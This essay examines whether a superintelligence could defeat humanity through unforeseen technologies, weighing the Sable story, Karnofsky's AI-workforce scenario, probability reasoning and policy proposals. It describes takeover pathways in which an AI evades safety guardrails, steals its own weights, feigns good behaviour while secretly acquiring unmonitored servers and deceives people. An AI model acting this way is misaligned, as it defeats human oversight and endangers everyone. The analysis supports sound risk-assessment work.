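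Yudkowsky and Soares tried to escape the demand for a concrete pathway by writing a story and warning readers not to take its details seriously. Three chapters of their book follow Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets around its safety guardrails, steals a copy of its own program, runs the copy unmonitored and gains access to biology laboratories. It starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. It then covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

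*Why did you pick this setup?*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that any guess about the exact path will probably be wrong. It describes the book's story as one arbitrary route among many to the same outcome. It suggests that unconvinced readers write an equally detailed story of their own, and adds that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to control.

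Kraus finds the story's human characters unbelievable. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt Sable without question. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years.

In a partly comparable real case, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the world was more attentive than it is in the book. That September, Axios had reported that researchers at Anthropic were publicly warning that rogue AI could destroy humanity. This supports Kraus's criticism of the plot, although people can be alarmed about a danger without having an effective defence against it.

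A video version changed several details. In the book, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video drops the memory for simplicity, and that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger. The ending stayed the same. That could mean that many routes lead to defeat, or only that a storyteller who has already chosen an ending can always find steps that reach it. We can't tell which from the story, because its writer decides whether each step succeeds.

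### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, but often makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second group's was 0.47 per cent.

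The second group's answer was more than three times as high, although the suspension would happen in every case in which both events happened. In general, for any events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The forecasters found the suspension easier to imagine because the invasion gave them a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. About 85 per cent of 142 students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The wording of the question affects how many people make the mistake. In a problem about heart attacks, 65 per cent did when they estimated percentages, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description.

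So a reader may find Sable's plot more believable than the bare claim that a superintelligence would win somehow, even though the plot is much less likely. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes a related complaint, that most AI disaster scenarios rely on assumptions that compound. In Kraus's summary, Sable takes seven steps up to and including the invention of the tiny factories. If each has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all seven is:

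0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. A critic who shows that Sable's route is unlikely has not shown that defeat is unlikely, because other routes may exist. With five separate routes, each with a 21 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.21)^5 ≈ 0.69

That calculation assumes that the routes fail independently, and many would not. A failed attempt could alert the defenders, for instance. The routes may also share a step. If they all begin with the AI escaping from its company's servers, and better security cuts the chance of an escape to 20 per cent, the chance that any of them succeeds cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many routes there are.

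This helps show which criticisms of a story matter. Kraus suggests that biology laboratories could tighten their security, which would block Sable but not an AI that never needed a laboratory. He also suggests that companies could protect their AI systems from theft and use cheap language models to monitor those systems for signs of a plot. Those measures would obstruct Sable and nearly every other AI that had to escape and prepare in secret. A critic who identifies an obstacle common to most routes has a good answer to the claim that the details are arbitrary.

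### The dispute over tiny machines

The microscopic factories in the Sable story have a precedent in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned that such machines might escape and consume the living world, a danger now known as "grey goo".

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines could not work. He said that a tool for placing single atoms would also be made of atoms, so its fingers would be too fat, and the atoms it was moving would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules with their own machinery. Smalley answered that cells work in water and cannot make materials such as steel. They still disagreed in their final published exchange in 2003.

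Shariatmadari (2025) reports in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that Yudkowsky at first saw superintelligence as the only protection from nanotechnology, and founded the organisation that is now MIRI to build it. Yudkowsky later decided that building it would kill everyone. Thorstad considers these changing predictions of doom a bad record. Shariatmadari agrees that the 2010 prediction failed, but observes that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and always predicting disaster, and still be right.

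In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence could defeat humanity with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. He offered this as a lower bound, meaning a superintelligence would have at least one method that good and might well find a better one.

titotal, whose chess experiments tested how far skill makes up for missing pieces, examined the idea in a 2023 essay. The term had almost no existence outside Yudkowsky's own writing. Other researchers had used computers to simulate ways of building diamond atom by atom, but experiments had made very little progress, and nobody was close to building a machine this way, let alone one that could copy itself. titotal concluded that such machines were a remote prospect at best, without claiming to have refuted every other way in which an AI might kill people.

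A defender of Yudkowsky could point to algae, which are microscopic, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from common materials. They show that physical law permits self-copying machines of that general kind. But algae run short of nutrients, other organisms eat them, and they have not taken over the Earth in more than a billion years. Yudkowsky's argument depends on machines that escape those limits, and the existence of algae doesn't show that anybody could build them.

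The lower bound also supports the conclusion less than it appears to. If diamondoid machines turn out to be impractical, a superintelligence might still have something better, but the example would no longer be a reason to think so. Supporters who drop a failed example and remain just as confident in the conclusion must have had other grounds for it from the start.

### Pathways that need no new inventions

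Other writers have described how AI could win with means that people already understand. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues from the size of an AI workforce rather than its brilliance. He imagines several hundred million AI copies, more than a thousand for every Google employee. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet.

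The greatest weakness of this workforce is that people could switch off its computers. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to behave well at first, while companies copy them and give them more to do. Meanwhile they would try to acquire a "headquarters", a place with servers that nobody else controlled. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or falsify a company's records to make its machines seem busy with ordinary work. From there they could earn money, buy more computers and build or take over military equipment. Governments might hesitate to attack once the headquarters could defend itself.

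Karnofsky answers several objections. AIs without bodies could hire people and operate machines remotely. The spread of AI among rival companies and governments would help people only if some of the AIs stayed on their side. There would probably be warning signs, but civil wars have warning signs too, and people still move quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together.

Critics can check much of this. They can estimate how many copies the world's computers could run, find out whether banks and landlords would notice such customers, and test whether separate AI systems cooperate in secret. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would work together against humanity, because he is asking only whether they could win. He is least specific about the final step, in which they develop enough military power to overcome everyone else. He mentions advanced weapons, robots and widespread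 hacking, but doesn't estimate how much of each they would need.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote their paper for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?". They sort every event in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by asking whether somebody meant to kill and, if so, who. This gives five categories, each with a story:

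| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy, farming becomes unprofitable and people starve |
| States | Automated drone fleets respond to small border violations until a world war begins |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one of them releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds before carrying it out |
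| AI | A social media system obtains a more general AI, seizes the internet and wins a war with the help of human supporters |

The categories cover every case because they divide up intentions rather than methods. The taxonomy therefore fully answers who would be responsible but only partly answers "But how?". Four of the stories rely on recognisable means such as hunger, drones, disease and robots. In the story about terrorists, they practise until their plan works, and then most or all people die. The story doesn't identify the weapon they use, so it leaves out the step that a sceptic would most want to see.

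Karnofsky, Critch and Tsimerman answer the complaint that nobody can describe, without inventing something magical, how AI could defeat humanity. But Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and a list of possibilities is not evidence that any of them is likely. Only the last of their stories describes a conflict that an AI starts for its own ends.

### What sceptics can fairly ask

Sceptics make some unreasonable demands. Nobody can give a full blueprint for a technology that only a superintelligence could invent, and publishing a blueprint for a weapon that people could already build would be dangerous. It is also unfair to insist on an example, refute one of its details and then conclude that no example exists.

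Sceptics can reasonably ask four less demanding questions. How, in general terms, would the technology give its owner power over everyone else? What materials, energy, equipment and human help would it need? How long would it take to develop and use? What would limit it? The answers can be as rough as Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb, which was too low but still useful.

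The pathways that writers have proposed do unequally well on these questions.

| Pathway | Mechanism | Resources | Time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's geoengineering | Gases overheat the planet | A few hundred million tonnes of gas | Long enough to make the gas unnoticed | Inspectors could find the factories |
| Karnofsky's AI workforce | Numbers, money and human allies | Computers for hundreds of millions of copies | Unclear | People could find the servers and switch them off |
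| Diamondoid machines | Tiny machines copy themselves | A working design and the means to build the first one | Unclear | Nobody has shown that they would work |
| An unnamed technology | Unknown | Unknown | Soon enough to win, by assumption | The laws of physics |

The last row shows why Brooks's objection still has force. Supporters of the argument give an unnamed technology the properties the argument needs, and nobody can compare those properties with anything. They could improve on this without naming the technology by saying, for example, that they expect it to come from biology, to need only an ordinary laboratory, and to leave defenders less than a month to respond. Others could then look for reasons why nothing in biology works that fast, and might not find any.

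Even these questions would have misled people about the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1933, nobody could have given a mechanism for releasing the energy that Rutherford and Soddy had calculated thirty years earlier. A sceptic who dismissed the idea for that reason would have agreed with Rutherford and been wrong, since the bomb was built twelve years later. If nobody can answer the questions about a technology, that is a good reason to think it less likely, but not to rule it out.

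## How much weight unnamed technologies should carry

Someone who can neither describe an undiscovered decisive technology nor rule one out still has to decide how likely it is. Philosophers of science face a similar problem when they ask how confident to be in the best available theory, since the true theory might be one nobody has thought of. They call this possibility the *catch-all hypothesis*.

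### The catch-all hypothesis

The probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list is complete. In a 1962 discussion, reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. The philosopher Abner Shimony dealt with this in 1970 by adding one more entry:

P(H1) + P(H2) + … + P(Hn) + P(catch-all) = 1

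*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of why people should reserve some probability for explanations they haven't thought of. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She thinks a dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The chance of that is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one, so if those were the only possibilities, she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Instead she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, which would explain the results perfectly. If she had given zero probability to everything outside her two hypotheses, the ordinary rules for updating probabilities would have kept the probability of contaminated strips at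 zero.

It is harder to say how much probability the extra entry should get. Shimony refused to give it a number, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of its "utter intractability". People judge a hypothesis largely by how well it predicts the evidence, but "something else" makes no specific predictions.

In 1992 the philosopher John Earman described the catch-all as a reserve of probability for theories that do not exist yet. Each new theory takes its probability from this reserve, so the probabilities of the older theories don't change. Earman was dissatisfied with this because later theories get less and less. For example, if the catch-all starts at 20 per cent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 10 per cent and the tenth gets about 0.02 per cent, though the tenth may be just as plausible as the first.

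In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson (2024) thinks philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty. People can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it is. She imagines someone who has heard only of novels and poetry and is given a wrapped book. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect a book that is neither.

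A track record can even provide a failure rate. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. An engineer can use that figure without knowing how a particular dam would fail, and it includes kinds of failure nobody had thought of. There is no such figure for superintelligence.

### What the history of science can show

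The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories at least as plausible as the ones they accepted. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes his explanation that the human mind is "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities. If he is right, a different kind of mind might find some of what people miss.

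Stanford's view puts a limit on confidence. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that if at least one unknown theory is probably as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all should be about as probable as that best theory. Even after scientists have eliminated every other known theory, the survivor's probability cannot then rise much above one half:

P(best) / (P(best) + P(catch-all)) ≤ 1/2

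The same essay objects that Stanford's history shows only that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that any remain to be found. This objection applies to weapons too, since the forecasting record shows that experts missed important inventions but not how many decisive ones are still undiscovered.

Weapons also differ from theories, because only one of several rival theories can be true, whereas there could be ten undiscovered decisive technologies or none. A person can consistently believe that if a superintelligence won, it would almost certainly have used a technology nobody had listed, and that it is very unlikely to win. Evidence that people seldom foresee inventions mainly supports the first belief, and gives much less support to a forecast that humanity will lose.

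### The missing branches

Psychologists have tested how well people allow for things missing from a list. *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, describes experiments using a diagram, called a fault tree, of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

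Other students saw a diagram with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably did not cover everything. To account for the missing branches, they needed to move those branches' entire share into "other", but they moved only a small part of it.

| Group | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
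| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, but they did a little better than that suggests. They moved about 40 per cent of the missing share into "other", compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same diagram. Only 29 mechanics took part, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that knowing more about a subject reduced the error without eliminating it. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations and concluded that people seem to make the error mainly because they judge how likely a fault is by how easily it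 comes to mind.

In another of the 1978 experiments, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail overall. Someone who considers only nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering, as the RAND researchers did, may similarly underestimate both the total danger and how much of it comes from other methods.

We cannot use the experiments to work out how large a correction to make. The researchers knew that the branches they had removed were common causes of trouble, but nobody knows whether the list of decisive technologies is missing anything. If the diagram had been complete, a student who gave "other" 14 per cent would have given it too much.

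People can also overestimate remote dangers. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing such a danger can make it seem more likely, because it becomes easier to imagine. In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised the possibility that genetic engineering might create dangerous organisms. The scariest stories got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical. Some leading researchers soon regretted having spoken. In the 1978 experiments, people also gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one, so a long list of strange weapons could raise a reader's estimate without adding any evidence.

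### Why a number is hard to get

Biologists can sometimes estimate how much they have yet to find. I. J. Good, whose idea of an ultraintelligent machine influenced Vinge, published a method for this in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked at Bletchley Park. The *Good–Turing estimate* is:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all cases seen

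Suppose a naturalist catches 50 moths belonging to 12 species, four of them only once. The chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is about 4/50, or 8 per cent. The method works because a species caught only once was new when the naturalist caught it. If many species have been caught only once, new ones are still turning up often.

The naturalist's estimate works only if the moths are caught more or less at random, the population stays much the same, and the species can be told apart. Weapons meet none of these conditions. Inventors build on one another's work, and a superintelligence would search differently from the people who produced the existing sample. The categories are also arbitrary. If the atomic bomb, the tank, poison gas and radar are each a separate kind, all four kinds appear only once and the estimate is 4/4, or 100 per cent. If the bomb and gas are grouped as weapons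 of mass killing, and the tank and radar as machines that help an army fight, no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero. Even a reliable estimate would give only the chance that the next weapon is new, not the chance that it is decisive.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord used judgement rather than a formula to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen man-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. He asks readers to imagine scientists in 1930 listing the existential risks of the coming century. They would have missed most of the man-made risks in his book, including nuclear weapons. Ord says his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

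The 1930 example is a good reason to expect today's lists to be incomplete, but a weaker reason to choose 1 in 30, since none of the risks those scientists would have missed has yet caused an existential catastrophe. Ord also counts AI separately, so a superintelligence that won with an unforeseen weapon would belong under his 1 in 10 for AI. His 1 in 30 is therefore not an estimate of how likely such a weapon is to exist or work.

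*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls and no black one, but Bostrom thinks they have been lucky rather than careful. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Physicists did not know beforehand that making one would be so hard.

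A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns the urn into numbers. If every possible proportion of black balls seemed equally likely at the start, and *n* draws have produced none, the chance of at least one in the next *k* draws is:

k / (n + k + 1)

After 1,000 harmless inventions, the chance of a black ball is about 9 per cent in the next 100 and about 50 per cent in the next 1,000, so a superintelligence that doubled the number of human inventions would be as likely as not to draw one. But much of that 50 per cent comes from the starting assumption, and starting from the belief that black balls are very rare would give a much lower figure. It is also unclear what counts as one invention.

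The urn is a misleading model of a conflict in two ways. A hostile superintelligence would search for dangerous technologies rather than draw at random, which makes success more likely than Laplace's rule suggests. But a decisive strategic advantage requires a technology that its owner can survive and control, and there may be fewer of these than black balls, which ruin the civilisation that invents them.

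Extreme probability estimates deserve particular suspicion. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 per cent of the time. This result is a reason to doubt both a sceptic who puts the chance of defeat at one in a million and a believer who puts the chance of survival that low.

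### Multiplying the steps

A reader who distrusts a single number can divide it into parts. Assume that a superintelligence exists and is in conflict with humanity. The chance that it wins with an unnamed technology is then:

chance = exists × found × built in time × not countered

Each factor is the probability that a condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. "Found", for example, is the chance that the superintelligence discovers a decisive technology if one exists. The product of the four factors is about 6 per cent if each is 0.5, and about 66 per cent if each is 0.9.

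The machine might also win by a known route. If that has a 5 per cent chance and is independent of the unnamed technology, the total is:

total = 1 − (1 − unnamed) × (1 − 0.05)

| Each of the four factors | Wins with an unnamed technology | Wins by any route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 67% |

Few people could say confidently whether their estimate for "built in time" is closer to 0.5 or 0.9, yet using 0.9 instead of 0.5 for all four factors raises the result about tenfold. A single low factor also has a large effect. Someone who gives three factors 0.9 but sees only a 10 per cent chance that the machine could build the technology in time gets 7 per cent. Sceptics such as Lee, who stress slow experiments and the need for factories, can therefore accept most of the argument and still expect an unnamed technology to fail.

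The total depends little on whether the known and unnamed routes are independent. With factors of 0.5, it is between 6 and 11 per cent however the routes are related. Dependence among the four factors changes the total much more.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the world is "easy" or "hard". In an easy world, decisive technologies are plentiful, quick to build and difficult to stop, so each factor is 0.9. In a hard world each is 0.1. The average of every factor is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 6 per cent. But the correct answer is the average of the two products:

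(0.9^4 + 0.1^4) / 2 ≈ 0.33

The reader who multiplied the averages was wrong by a factor of five. Engineers know the mistake of treating linked failures as independent. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems for its reactor core, and in 1975 one fire damaged all of them because their electrical cables ran close together. If each system had a one in ten chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all five failing would have been one in 100,000.

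Speed and secrecy can conflict. A superintelligence that rushed to build a weapon might attract attention, which would give defenders a better chance to counter it. Working in secret would help it avoid them but slow it down.

Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each. That came to about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won the nomination. According to Yudkowsky, people who multiply the probabilities of stages forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, are reluctant to use probabilities close to 1, and leave out other ways of reaching the same end.

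One surprising result does not prove that 2 per cent was too low, since unlikely things happen. Silver later admitted that his early estimates of Trump's chances had not come from a statistical model. But Yudkowsky is right that cautious people can produce almost any small number by adding stages. If "found" and "built in time" are merged into one stage with a probability of 0.5, the four-factor model's result doubles to 12.5 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed.

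His objection is a reason to choose the factors carefully, but multiplying them is still valid. A victory by this route requires all four premises to be true, so anyone who is 95 per cent sure of the conclusion must put each factor at 0.95 or higher. Anyone who thinks even one factor is lower than that should be less sure of the conclusion.

### Unnamed defences

If we assign some probability to undiscovered weapons, we should also assign some to undiscovered defences. Baldwin did not foresee radar when he despaired of stopping bombers. However, nobody since 1945 has found a comparably effective defence against atomic bombs.

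Unforeseen considerations can favour either side of a decision. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) use the term *limited awareness* for not knowing all the possibilities that bear on a choice. Icelanders built their first hydroelectric plant in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. The planners did not consider climate change, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydroelectric power.

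The argument about superintelligence is open to a symmetry objection. Nobody knows what the machine or its opponents might invent, so the two unknowns may cancel out. Those opponents could include other AI systems, and a superintelligence loyal to people might discover the defence at about the same time as a hostile one discovered the weapon.

In the four-factor model, the "not countered" factor should account for unnamed defences. A reader who chose 0.9 for that factor after considering only existing armies and vaccines should lower it, but a reader who has already allowed for future defences should not count them twice.

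Unforeseen technologies would help attackers and defenders roughly equally if the defenders had loyal AI systems about as capable as the attacker, enough time to learn what they faced, and the means to deploy a defence wherever it was needed. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would have such loyal systems. Time may be an even greater problem, because defenders cannot tailor a defence to a weapon until they know what it is, and they may not find out until it is used.

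The attacker might have several unnamed weapons and need only one to work, so general defences would be more useful than tailored ones. For example, switching off the attacker's computers would stop every weapon that still depended on them.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team are pessimistic about *defensive acceleration*, a proposal to invest heavily in defensive technology to keep ahead of attackers. They argue that some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. That is a good reason not to assume that defence will keep up, but it does not show that attack has the advantage in every technology, least of all in ones nobody can describe.

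### From possibility to decision

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term *mere possibility arguments* for arguments that oppose an action only because it might lead to disaster. He does not dismiss them, since some actual disasters were once mere possibilities, but he recommends looking for equally plausible possibilities on the other side. If the action might just as well prevent the disaster, or if doing nothing might just as well cause it, the mere possibility of disaster is no guide to what to do.

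The two sides are often not equally plausible. Hansson suggests paying more attention to unspecified dangers when an action is new, when its effects have no clear limit in space or time, or when it disturbs a complex system. Steele and Stefánsson discuss such a case. In the 1920s, Australians who wanted to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, could keep pulling it up by hand or release a moth that might eat it. A planner who asked only whether the moth would eat the cactus would have missed that the moth could become a pest itself.

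The moth ate the cactus and did no such harm, but some other animals that Australians imported to control pests turned out badly. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to recognise when surprises are likely, even though they cannot predict the surprises. A planner could have known that nobody could call the moths back, whereas anyone could stop pulling up cactus. Like releasing the moth, building a superintelligence is new, far-reaching and perhaps impossible to undo.

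People can sometimes answer an argument from mere possibility without listing every danger. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create something that could destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. This reply also covers dangers that nobody has named, because such collisions had already happened many times. Nobody has a comparable reply about superintelligence, because no superintelligence has ever existed.

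A different worry is that enormous stakes will outweigh any doubt about the probability. In *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom developed in 2009, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal a fantastic reward in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until Pascal's own expected-value calculation favors handing over the wallet.

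The same arithmetic can make a tiny chance of extinction seem to outweigh everything else. A one in a trillion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. If the calculation also includes ten thousand trillion people who would never be born, the expected loss rises to 10,000 lives, even though the evidence about the danger is no better.

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison of his argument to Pascal's mugging because he thinks the probability of disaster is high. The comparison also fails for someone who arrives at 6 per cent by considering each factor, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. It is fair when someone's only reason for a probability above zero is that nobody can prove it is zero, because the same could be said of any number of other imaginary disasters.

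Governments have a more modest rule, the precautionary principle. In the version they adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these forbid every option, including doing nothing. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might delay medicines that would have saved many lives.

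The Rio version requires some idea of what a measure would achieve, which the four-factor model can help estimate. If governments could block every known route to an AI victory, the total would fall from 11 to 6 per cent for someone who puts each factor at 0.5, but only from 67 to 66 per cent for someone who puts each at 0.9. If they could instead halve the chance that an unnamed technology gets past the defenders, while leaving the known routes open, the totals would fall from 11 to 8 per cent and from 67 to 36 per cent.

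The weight people give to unnamed technologies affects which precautions they should take, as well as how many. Someone who gives them little weight should spend mostly on protection against known dangers, such as vaccines and safeguards for nuclear weapons. Someone who gives them a lot of weight should prefer measures that work whatever a superintelligence invents, such as monitoring AI systems, keeping them away from laboratories, or not building them.

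### Policies for weapons nobody can describe

Three policy documents from 2025 allow for unspecified weapons, and they recommend very different responses.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed close to dominance through AI, rivals could disrupt its project with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they would not have to know which weapon the project might produce.

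That is an advantage of the policy, but also a danger, because no inspector can confirm that a country is not developing a weapon nobody can describe, and a frightened government could always find a reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both countries built their bombs, and deterrence has held so far. To make mistaken attacks less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. Such rules would work best if they depended on something visible, such as the size of a computing project, rather than on guesses about what it might invent.

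Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats unanticipated weapons as one of many challenges that rapid progress would bring. It expects AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and it imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed in the same way. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

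Its recommendations are correspondingly general, and include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help people make collective decisions, and informing leaders before the rush begins. These measures would be useful even if no decisive weapon appeared. They would help most against a surprise that left people some time to respond, and least against an AI that struck in secret.

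Barnett and Scher want governments to have an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere. They favour using it to halt work on the most advanced systems until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which could take decades. One of the about 400 research questions in their agenda is how an American national project might use advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They can recommend a halt without answering that question, because a halt would prevent anyone from building an AI that could invent unforeseen technologies.

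They rate the risk of war as low under their plan and high under mutual threats of sabotage. The low rating seems optimistic if a powerful country refused to take part and others tried to force it to join. They acknowledge that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI.

Creating an off switch would cost much less than using it. Someone who puts the danger from unnamed technologies at 6 per cent might support the switch but oppose an immediate halt, while someone at 66 per cent would probably want both. Even a reader who gives unnamed technologies no weight could have reason to support the switch, because Barnett and Scher also intend it to prevent terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, a danger people can already describe.
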